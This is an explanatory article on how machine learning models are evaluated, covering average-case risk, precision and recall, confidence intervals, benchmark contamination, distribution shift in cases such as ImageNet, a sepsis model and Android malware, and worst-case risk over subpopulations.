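# Worst-case and average-case evaluation of machine learning models

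## What a held-out test measures

Evaluating a machine learning model means measuring how well the trained model does its task. The usual method is to set aside some labelled examples before training, run the finished model on them and count its mistakes. The score estimates average-case performance, which is how well the model does, on average, on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test examples. In worst-case evaluation, the evaluator looks for the model's lowest performance over a stated set of single inputs, populations of inputs, or attackers who choose inputs to make the model fail.

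People want both average-case and worst-case figures for a spam filter, for example. Its owner cares about its average performance on ordinary mail, but some senders have studied spam filters, and that average doesn't show how well the filter will handle their messages. Average performance is easier to define and measure, and the definitions of worst-case performance build on it.

### Loss, risk and the test distribution

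Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an answer f(x). Each input has a correct answer y, its label. A loss function turns the answer and the label into a number, higher for worse mistakes. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Other loss functions weigh mistakes unequally. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a needle-in-a-haystack problem in which a false alarm has a loss of 100, a correct detection has a loss of −1,000,000, and raising no alarm has a loss of 0. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and a test measures performance only relative to that choice.

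The test distribution is the probability distribution that the test's inputs and labels come from. Risk is the expected loss over it:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Under zero-one loss, risk is the probability of a mistake, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Nobody can compute it exactly, since that would take every case the distribution could produce, each with its right answer. What a developer can compute is the average loss on n held-out examples:

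estimated risk = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If every held-out example comes from the distribution the model will be used on, and the developer chose the model without using those examples, then each term in the sum has expected value R(f), by the definition of risk, and so does the average of the terms. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that the scores from many fresh test sets would centre on the true risk.

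If the examples are also independent of one another, the chance errors in the terms tend to cancel as n grows, and the estimate approaches the risk. Examples that meet both requirements, each drawn separately from the same distribution, are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Lecture slides from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria give the same conditions for this result, including the one about the model, and add that without them "things might go wrong".

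### Four outcomes and four metrics

Suppose a detector reads cases, such as medical scans or messages to a chatbot, and flags those it classifies as positive. Its developer tests it on 1,000 held-out cases, half of them truly positive. A confusion matrix is a table that sorts these cases by whether the detector flagged them and whether they were truly positive.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
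|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 true positives | 25 false positives | 475 |
| Not flagged | 50 false negatives | 475 true negatives | 525 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the detector got right: (450 + 475) / 1,000, or 92.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive: 450 / 475, or 94.7%. Recall is the share of actual positives the detector flagged: 450 / 500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives it left unflagged: 475 / 500, or 95%.

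Hardt and Recht list power, probability of detection and sensitivity as other names for recall. "Sensitivity" is the usual term in medicine. Engineers also use it for a model's response to small changes in its input, but here it always means recall.

The four figures measure different things, and two detectors with the same accuracy can differ on the other three. A second detector with 25 missed positives and 50 false alarms would also have an accuracy of 92.5%. But if the loss is 10 for a missed positive and 1 for a false alarm, the first detector's average loss is (50 × 10 + 25) / 1,000 = 0.525 per case and the second's is (25 × 10 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.30. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, and the 94.7% was measured on a test in which half the cases were positive.

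### The margin of error

Another 1,000 cases from the same distribution would have given a slightly different accuracy. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

The usual calculation uses the normal approximation. If the detector is right with probability p on each independent case, its share of right answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting the observed 0.925 for the unknown p gives √(0.925 × 0.075 / 1,000), or 0.0083. With 1,000 cases, the possible scores roughly follow a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The margin is therefore about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from 90.9% to 94.1%.

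This calculation is unreliable for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%. A detector that got all 1,000 cases right would have a margin of exactly zero, even though it could still make errors on other cases. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem. For independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that their average lies t or more away from the risk is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 4.3 points for 1,000 cases and widens the interval to between 88.2% and 96.8%. The interval is wider because the inequality holds for every sample size and every loss function with that range, and does not use the fact that this detector is usually right.

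Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many cases. They apply to the whole test, but recall is calculated from only the 500 positive cases, and its margin is 2.6 points by the normal approximation. Recall for a single hospital or language is calculated from even fewer cases.

Cross-validation uses each part of the data in turn as the test set and averages the results. It usually gives a better point estimate than a single held-out test set, but its training sets overlap, so its errors are not independent of each other. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark study of interval methods, found that intervals from a single split of 90% for training and 10% for testing were very reliable, because this dependence affects them least. A split that left only two thirds of the data for training was worse at estimating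 the risk of a model trained on all the data, because the smaller training set produced a weaker model and so the estimate was too high.

### What breaks when a condition fails

If the test examples come from a different distribution than the cases in use, the test error is still a sound estimate of risk, but only for the test distribution. Hardt and Recht give an example from handwritten digits. In the original data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the training digits came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the test digits from 500 high school students. The test error therefore estimated how well a model trained on the employees' handwriting would do on students' handwriting. MNIST, which became a standard benchmark, mixed the two sources before splitting them again. This made the training and test data alike, but no more like the digits on bank cheques.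 A bank that quotes an MNIST score for its cheque reader is therefore guessing about distribution shift, the difference between the data a model learned from or was tested on and the data it meets in use.

Dependence between examples leaves the average unbiased but makes the calculated margin of error too small. Suppose the detector's 1,000 cases were ten near-identical records from each of 100 patients, and the detector got each patient's records either all right or all wrong. The test then has only 100 separate results, so the margin of error is 5.2 points by the normal approximation, while the standard formula applied to all 1,000 cases gives 1.6.

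Hardt and Recht think the first train-test split may date from around 1960, when the researcher Woody Bledsoe received 1,800 scanned characters, 36 from each of 50 writers. He trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten. Splitting the data by writer was the careful choice, since it kept each person's handwriting from appearing in both sets. But the 360 test characters came from only ten people, so a margin of error computed as though they were independent draws from the population of writers would have been too narrow.

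An attacker can violate either part of the i.i.d. assumption, identical distribution or independence. Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda* that an attacker may supply inputs from a new distribution, or may find one input the model gets wrong and submit it repeatedly.

The remaining condition, that the test examples play no part in building the model, is harder to meet in ordinary practice. When a developer tests a model, changes it because of the score and tests it again, the test data have influenced the design. Hardt and Recht note that Richard Duda and Peter Hart already called this "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook. Statisticians have long advised leaving the test set unused until the end, but popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

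An artificial example shows how large the error can get. Suppose 100 detectors answer at random, but each always gives the same answer to the same case. Each has a true accuracy of 50% and scores a little above or below that by luck on 1,000 test cases. If the developer then reverses all the answers of the detectors that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will score about 60% on the same 1,000 cases and 50% on new ones. If the developer had instead fixed 100 detectors in advance and left them unchanged, all 100 scores would have been within 6.4 points of the detectors' true accuracies with 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a deviation on the order of √(log k / n) for k models chosen independently of the n test cases, and a bias of as much as √(k/n) when the models are chosen adaptively.

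To make held-out data reusable, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes letting developers query it only through a differentially private algorithm, whose output barely depends on any single record. Few benchmarks have needed such an elaborate method to stay useful. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks still supported progress after years of reuse. It offers a partial explanation, which is that when models make nearly the same mistakes, testing many of them amounts to testing far fewer. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, adds that the ranking of models usually carries over from one image dataset to another, though their accuracies do not. Benchmark results are therefore more useful for choosing between two models than for estimating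 how often a model will fail.

A held-out test can fail more directly for language models, because they train on text from the internet, which may include the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair problems taken from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

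How much a leak raises a score depends on how heavily the model trained on the leaked questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analysed older models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It compared each model's accuracy on the original wording with its accuracy on a paraphrase, which tests the same skill but not the memorized text, and subtracted the gap found in a model without that training. By this measure, training on the test set raised scores by 18.7 points on average. Training only on the legitimate training questions produced no such advantage. Among 47 public models, replacing the original questions with paraphrases hardly changed the ranking, and no model moved more than three places.

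Those public models are from Llama 3's generation or earlier, and newer evidence is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models (models before any training as assistants) on 20 benchmarks. When given a few test examples, some of the models wrote out others in full, including the questions, options and answers. The paper proposes recomputing each score with every leaked example marked wrong. If 40 of the running detector's 1,000 cases had leaked and it had answered all 40 correctly, its accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 88.5%. This correction is harsh because the detector might have answered some of the 40 correctly without the leak, but it gives an upper limit on how much the leak could have raised its accuracy.

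Bad labels distort the estimate even where nothing has leaked. On SWE-bench Verified, the "label" is a set of automatic tests that a repair must pass. OpenAI's reviewers audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), about a sixth of the benchmark. Many of the flawed tests rejected working programs, so a model's error rate on these problems partly reflects mistakes in the tests.

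### The average and the worst case

Even if the test cases are drawn i.i.d. from the distribution of use, the labels are correct, and nobody has used the test set to develop the model, the test gives no guarantee about the worst input. Collecting more data does not change that. Risk weights the loss on each input by that input's probability, so under zero-one loss an input that occurs once in a billion cases adds at most a billionth to the risk. Increasing the test set from 1,000 cases to 100,000 reduces the margin of error on the detector's accuracy from 1.6 points to 0.16, but the larger set almost certainly still doesn't include that input.

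A held-out test can also miss less extreme cases. Suppose one kind of case makes up one in 10,000 and the detector gets every one of them wrong. This lowers its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing none of them. For a system that fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The largest loss in a sample shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but the sample can't rule out a worse one without further assumptions.

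A failure that happens once in a billion cases is tolerable for many uses, but it matters when a single failure would have severe consequences or when someone is looking for it.

Statisticians worked out the choice between average-case and worst-case standards well before it arose in machine learning. MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald* traces the definitions to a 1939 paper, and Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) sets out the full theory. The true state of the world is unknown, and a decision rule has a risk for each possible state, which is its expected loss if that state is the true one. If the decision-maker has a prior, meaning a probability for each state before seeing any data, the natural choice is the rule with the lowest average risk under that prior. Wald calls this rule a Bayes solution, and its average risk is the Bayes risk. The minimax rule has the smallest maximum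 risk over all the states. Wald thought it generally reasonable when no prior exists or the prior is unknown.

For the detector, let the two states be "the case is positive" and "the case is negative". The detector errs on 10% of positives and 5% of negatives. Suppose the developer could adjust its flagging threshold so that it errs on 8% of each.

| | Error on positives | Error on negatives | Average, half positive | Maximum |
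|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Adjusted threshold | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Someone who knows that half the cases are positive should keep the original threshold. Someone who has no idea of the mix and wants the best guarantee should adjust it and accept half a percentage point more error on an even mix. Wald also connects the two standards by showing that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule is a Bayes solution for the least favorable prior, the one under which even the best rule has the highest average risk. In this example, any prior that makes positives at least 60% of cases is least favorable, because the original threshold then averages 8% error or more and the adjusted one is at least as good.

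Wald's worst case is the state with the highest risk, and the risk in each state is still an average over the data that state produces. The adjusted detector can therefore have a maximum risk of 8% and still miss a particular positive case every time.

Computer scientists make the same distinction when they analyse algorithms, where the worst case usually means a single input. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item from a list, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and then sorts the two parts in the same way. If it always picks the first item, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order. If the list is already in order, every division leaves one part empty, and it needs 499,500. Lists already in order are common in practice, so the average over random orders is a poor guide to performance in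 ordinary use, and an even poorer one to performance under attack.

An analyst can find the list on which quicksort performs worst by reasoning about a few lines of code, but this is rarely possible for a neural network with billions of learned parameters. Carlini and colleagues observe that averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand samples is often enough to estimate average-case performance, but that nothing so simple works for the worst case, which is usually intractable to compute exactly. Evaluators therefore have to search for failures, and they may find none only because the search was weak.

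Worst-case evaluations also have to specify what they search over. The detector in the running example made 75 mistakes in its test, and under zero-one loss each of them is already a worst-case input. Only a narrower question is informative, such as how accurate the detector is on the group of patients it serves worst, or how many of its 925 right answers would stay correct after small changes to the inputs.

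## How accuracy, precision and recall move when the data change

The detector's accuracy of 92.5% is a weighted average of its recall and its specificity, and the weights come from the data. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity, then

accuracy = π × r + (1 − π) × s

Recall is an average over the positive cases, and specificity is an average over the negative ones. Precision is an average over the flagged cases, so its weights depend on both the data and the detector. These figures can all change with the data, even if the detector still gives the same answer to every input.

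### When positives become rare

Suppose half the test cases were positive, but only 1% of the cases the detector sees in use are. If nothing else changes, recall stays at 90% and specificity at 95%. Out of 10,000 cases in use, 100 are positive, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 negatives, which is 495 false alarms.

Accuracy rises from 92.5% to about 95%, because the detector does better on negatives and they now carry almost all the weight. Precision falls from 94.7% to 90 / 585, or 15.4%. The general formula is

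precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × (1 − s))

The formula for precision is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a case is positive, multiplied by r / (1 − s), the recall divided by the false alarm rate. For this detector the multiplier is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. When half the cases are positive, the odds that a flag is right are 18 to 1. At 1% prevalence, the odds that a case is positive are 1 to 99, so the odds that a flag is right are 18 to 99. To make half the flags right at that prevalence, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% without losing any recall.

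Accuracy does not reflect this. At 1% prevalence, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate, four percentage points more than the detector.

### When the positives become harder

Recall doesn't depend on prevalence, so it can look like a fixed property of the detector. But it does depend on which positives arrive. Suppose 90% of the positives in the test are of an easy kind that the detector catches 99% of the time, and the other 10% are of a hard kind that it catches 9% of the time. Then

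recall = 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%

If attackers send only the hard kind, recall is 9%. They can do this without knowing how the detector works, by noticing which of their attempts get through and sending more like those.

When positives are rare, developers often report recall, F1 or AUC instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that give each case a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Suppose an easy positive outscores a random negative 99.5% of the time and a hard positive does so 60% of the time. The table shows all five metrics for the same detector on four test distributions.

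| Test distribution | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% positive, 90% of them easy | 92.5% | 94.7% | 90% | 92.3% | 0.96 |
| 1% positive, 90% of them easy | 95.0% | 15.4% | 90% | 26.3% | 0.96 |
| 50% positive, all hard | 52.0% | 64.3% | 9% | 15.8% | 0.60 |
| 1% positive, all hard | 94.1% | 1.8% | 9% | 3.0% | 0.60 |

Recall and AUC are the same in the top two rows, which is a good reason to report them when prevalence varies. But both are averages over the positives in the test, so they fall sharply when all the positives are hard, and the top row can't be used to predict how far. F1 changes with both prevalence and the kind of positive. In the bottom row, the detector misses 91 of every 100 positives, yet its accuracy is higher than in the original test.

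AUC also depends on which negatives are in the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model that the hospital records company Epic Systems supplies to hospitals across the US. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system, its AUC was 0.89. Among the 43,247 patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 0.75. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. These visits probably account for much of the higher overall figure, because it is easier to tell a septic patient from someone well enough to go home than from another patient who needs a hospital bed.

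### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. In label shift, the prevalence changes, but positive cases look the same as before, and so do negative cases. Moving a model that reads scans from a specialist clinic to general screening causes label shift if the disease looks the same in both places.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same correct label. For example, a photo classifier may start to receive more pictures taken at night. The switch from easy to hard positives is also a covariate shift, as long as no input's correct label changes.

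In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. Dutta and colleagues scored the sepsis model's predictions on the same encounters against three official definitions of sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.89 under the broadest definition, with 5,832 positive encounters, 0.85 under the middle one, with 3,881, and 0.94 under the narrowest, with 2,366. The hospital system had trained the model on the broadest definition, yet its AUC was highest on the narrowest, which the US government uses for hospital quality reporting. Its precision was highest on the broadest definition, where prevalence was also highest.

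Each kind of shift calls for a different correction. Under label shift, recall and specificity stay the same, so a developer can work out the new prevalence from the share of cases the detector flags. The detector in the running example flags 5% of negatives and 90% of positives, so the share it flags is 0.05 + 0.85π, where π is the prevalence. If it flags 5.85% of cases, the prevalence is 1%. But if that 1% consists entirely of hard positives, the detector flags only 5.04% of cases, and the same calculation gives a prevalence of about 0.05%, which would lead the developer to conclude that there are almost no attackers.

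Under covariate shift, the developer can reweight the old test cases by how much more or less common each has become. If attackers send only hard positives, each hard positive gets a weight of 10 and each easy one gets 0. This gives the correct recall of 9% on average, but the estimate is very rough because the original test had only about 50 hard positives, of which the detector caught four or five. Reweighting can't help with inputs that were absent from the test, and concept shift requires new labels.

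Some inputs belong to none of the classes a model has learned. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, points out that standard test data contain no such inputs and so can't measure whether a model rejects them. Spratling also argues that an image's distance from the training images is a poor predictor of how hard it is to classify. Two photos of an object from different angles may have few pixels in common and both be easy to classify, while a tiny alteration to one of them may make the model misclassify it. A developer therefore can't tell how much performance will drop from how large a shift in the data looks.

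### ImageNet, collected twice

In a well-known study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured such a loss on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, taking candidate photos from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid workers marked the photos that showed the named object, and the researchers selected 10,000 with approval rates similar to those of the original photos.

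Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best classifier dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss that the researchers equate to about five years of progress in the field. Chance can't explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Tuning models to the old test set doesn't seem to explain it either. If it did, newer models should have lost more, because there had been more opportunity to tune them. Instead, each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

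Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To see how sensitive the scores were to how images were selected, they drew three test sets from the same pool of candidate images, changing only how they used the workers' approval rates.

| Rule for choosing images | Average approval rate | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the approval rates of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
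| Take images with at least 70% approval | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest approval | 93% | +2.1 points |

Average accuracy differed by 14 points across the three sets, even though the researchers had removed incorrect images from all of them by hand. The gap came from a choice in how the sets were built, which most users of a benchmark would never hear about, and it was larger than the accuracy differences among nearly all the neural networks in the study.

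*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the original drop to noise in the approval rates, which came from about ten workers per image. If 60% of people would approve a photo, there is still about a one-in-six chance that at least eight out of ten workers will approve it. The Flickr pool probably contained more of these doubtful photos than ImageNet, whose builders had already filtered it, so matching on the noisy rates let too many of them into the new set. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 new workers, the average approval rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

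Some correct answers were also marked wrong. Many photos show several objects but have only one official label, and a model that names another object in the picture gets no credit. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) tested 315 models and found accuracy drops of roughly 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. Accepting any valid label reduced the drops to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of the models lost less than one point.

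They attribute this to more of the new photos having more than one valid label, about 48% against 16% of the originals. But these figures come from separate relabelling projects that used different methods. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, which they cite, found 34.4% for the new photos and 30.0% for the originals, so the real difference may be much smaller. This explanation may also overlap with the one from Engstrom and colleagues, since workers may be less likely to approve a label when the picture contains several objects.

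### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals rely on, has similar problems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's own documents and other reports had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*. At the hospital's alert threshold, recall was 33% and precision was 12%.

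Part of this gap is concept shift. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

The second version is better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. For the comparison, they set the threshold at each site to give 60% recall.

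| Health system | Prevalence | Specificity | Precision | AUC | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 0.82 | 38.9% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 0.85 | 44.2% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 0.90 | 71.5% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 0.92 | 60.3% |

Applied to the first two columns and a recall of 60%, the precision formula gives 13%, 25%, 27% and 22%. These are within about two points of the measured values, as one would expect with rounded inputs. But a hospital could not have predicted its precision from its own prevalence and another hospital's specificity. Emory and Michigan have similar prevalence, yet Emory's precision is almost twice as high, because the model raises false alarms for 6% of patients without sepsis at Emory and 17% at Michigan.

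The model did better at the two systems where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department (last column). That mix of cases may explain the difference, because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. The pattern resembles the example of easy and hard positives, but four sites are too few to separate this explanation from others, such as the sicker patients at Michigan and Oregon.

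To reach the same recall of 60%, the hospitals needed different thresholds, ranging from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that used another's threshold would have had a different recall.

Precision and recall also depend on what counts as one prediction. The table counts each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Counting every score as a separate prediction of sepsis in the next four hours gave recall between 25% and 44% and precision between 2% and 4% at the same thresholds. The per-encounter figures are more useful to a hospital that wants a watchlist of patients, while the per-score figures are more useful to one that expects staff to respond to each alert.

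### Malware from later years

Malware writers alter their programs to avoid detection by security classifiers, and ordinary software also changes over time. If a developer randomly splits apps from all years into training and test sets, the detector learns from malware that did not yet exist when some of the test apps appeared. *TESSERACT* (2024), a framework for testing malware classifiers, is designed to remove this bias from evaluations. In its experiments, regular retraining did not always keep performance steady.

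Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, measured the decline over more than a decade. They collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, and held out the last month of each of those years as an ordinary test. They then tested the same detectors on later apps. These are the average results for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees:

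| Test apps | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, held-out months | 98.3% | 2.7% | 97.5% |
| 2016–2017 | 49.5% | 1.9% | 59.5% |
| 2018–2025 | 35.9% | 1.3% | 47.2% |

By the last period, the detector missed almost two thirds of malware, while raising fewer false alarms than in the first. If 10% of apps were malware throughout, these average rates would give a precision of about 80% in the first period and 75% in the last. Someone who checked just the flagged apps would see only a slight decline, because they would not see the missed malware.

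AUC was also a poor guide to the trend. It fell from 0.996 to 0.74 in 2016–2017, then rose to 0.78 in the last period even though recall at the detector's threshold kept falling.

The exact numbers depend on how Haque and colleagues built the dataset. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three products, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. They also aimed for equal numbers of malware and harmless apps but couldn't find enough malware for some recent years, so part of the fall in F1 reflects the smaller share of malware in those years. Recall doesn't depend on that share, but it varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of 23 points within the last period.

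*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from the same laboratory, tests whether more information about each app would prevent the decline. It describes 858,859 apps by their code and permissions, their behaviour when run in isolation, and the pattern of calls between their functions. With code and permissions alone, LightGBM's F1 was 91.6% on apps from the training period, 40.3% on later apps and 35.7% on the latest. The best combination of the three descriptions scored 92.6%, 39.7% and 47.9% on the same groups. The combination helped most on the latest apps, but its score there was still only about half its score on apps from the training period.

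### Tests built from earlier models' mistakes

When models score near 100% on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from items that existing models get wrong. They may filter a large pool automatically, or ask people to write questions until a model gets one wrong. These tests, often called adversarial benchmarks, are harder than average, but they don't measure a new model's worst case.

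Suppose a developer makes a test out of the 75 cases that the running detector got wrong. That detector scores 0% on it by construction. A new detector also made 75 mistakes on the original 1,000 cases, but only 45 of them were the same. It scores 30 / 75, or 40%, on the new test and looks far better than the old detector, although the two are equally accurate on the original cases. The hardest test for the new detector would consist of its own 75 mistakes, 30 of which are missing from this test.

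In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 different models to filter easy examples out of test sets for language models. Stronger filtering models led to lower scores for the models under evaluation. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to fool a model, scores fell broadly, but disproportionately for the model the writers had tried to fool. A ranking on such a test therefore puts that model at a disadvantage.

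Developers also train new models on these harder collections, and then a change in score has two causes. The test contains more difficult items, which lowers the score, and the model itself has changed because it learned from different examples. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separate the two by writing accuracy as a weighted average over levels of difficulty:

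accuracy = p(1) × A(1) + p(2) × A(2) + …

Here p(h) is the share of items at difficulty level h, and A(h) is the model's accuracy on those items. A harder test changes p(h), and different training changes A(h).

One study measured an image's difficulty by how often a group of earlier models misclassified it. It then built a harder version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, by choosing half the images at random and the other half from the most difficult that remained. It trained two kinds of network on each version.

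| Network | Trained and tested on the original mix | Trained on the harder mix, tested on the original | Trained and tested on the harder mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 77.1% | 76.7% | 69.1% |
| Simpler network | 43.2% | 33.8% | 26.6% |

The convolutional network's measured accuracy falls eight points, from 77.1% to 69.1%, almost entirely because the test is harder. After retraining on the harder mix, it is only 0.4 points worse on the original images. The simpler network loses 9.4 points on the original images after the same retraining, and the harder test accounts for the remaining 7.2 points of its drop.

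A developer who knows the original share of each difficulty level can also use the formula to estimate the score on the original test from results on the harder one. For the two retrained networks, this gave 76.4% and 33.6%, close to the measured 76.7% and 33.8%. The same arithmetic works for the detector's recall. When half of the positives in a test are hard, recall is 54%, and restoring the weights to 90% easy and 10% hard brings it back to 90%.

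This works only if the items at each difficulty level are typical of the original items at that level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues broke this condition when they also balanced the classes among the hard images in a set of clothing photos, and the estimate for the simpler network was 78.8% when the true figure was 75.0%. Questions that people wrote to fool a particular model may have no counterpart in the original data, and then they can't be used to recover the original performance.

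Selecting the items a model gets wrong raises the share of mislabelled items, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled item is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and compared the results with a later project in which people relabelled the whole set. Of all the original labels, 11.1% were wrong, but among the 1,892 images that every classifier was marked wrong on, 61% were. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants. The same selection may also have contributed to the high rate of flawed problems in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, because the reviewers looked at problems that a model had failed to solve consistently.

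Checking the labels by hand removes much of the problem. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed. Their accuracy was 22% on the whole set and 44% on the 444 images where two relabelling projects agreed that only the labelled class was present. The checked images were still hard, but the unchecked set had made the models look much worse than they were. ImageNet-A, a published set of photos that an earlier classifier got wrong, seems to have avoided the problem because people picked out clear pictures of single objects for it. One annotator relabelled a sample of ImageNet-A for Guo and found errors in 10% of the images whose correct label could be decided, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself.

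## Finding the worst subpopulation or test distribution

A developer rarely knows in advance how the data will change. Instead of guessing one new test distribution, the developer can consider a whole set of them and work out how the model would do on the worst. If 𝒬 is the set, then

worst-case risk over 𝒬 = the largest value of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)] for any distribution Q in 𝒬

This is Wald's maximum risk, with test distributions as the possible states of the world. Researchers also call it distributionally robust risk, and training a model to minimize it is called distributionally robust optimization.

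The worst-case risk depends on which distributions 𝒬 contains. If 𝒬 contains only the original test distribution, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk. If 𝒬 contains every possible distribution, a single mistake makes the worst-case risk 100% under zero-one loss. Evaluators have to choose a set between these extremes.

This choice matters a lot for the detector in the running example, whose error is 1% on the easy 90% of positives and 91% on the hard 10%.

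### Named groups

The simplest set of test distributions consists of groups the evaluator can name, such as hospitals or languages, and every mixture of them. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so no mixture can be worse than the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses this fact to replace a search over infinitely many mixtures with a comparison of a few groups. The evaluator measures accuracy on each group and reports the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy, which is 9% if the groups are easy and hard positives.

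With many small groups, the lowest measured accuracy tends to be below the worst group's true accuracy. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 cases from each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will average a little under 82%.

The list of groups may also miss the people a model serves worst. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give the example of models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Their error varies considerably between combinations of age and race, and an evaluator who looked at age and race separately would not see this variation.

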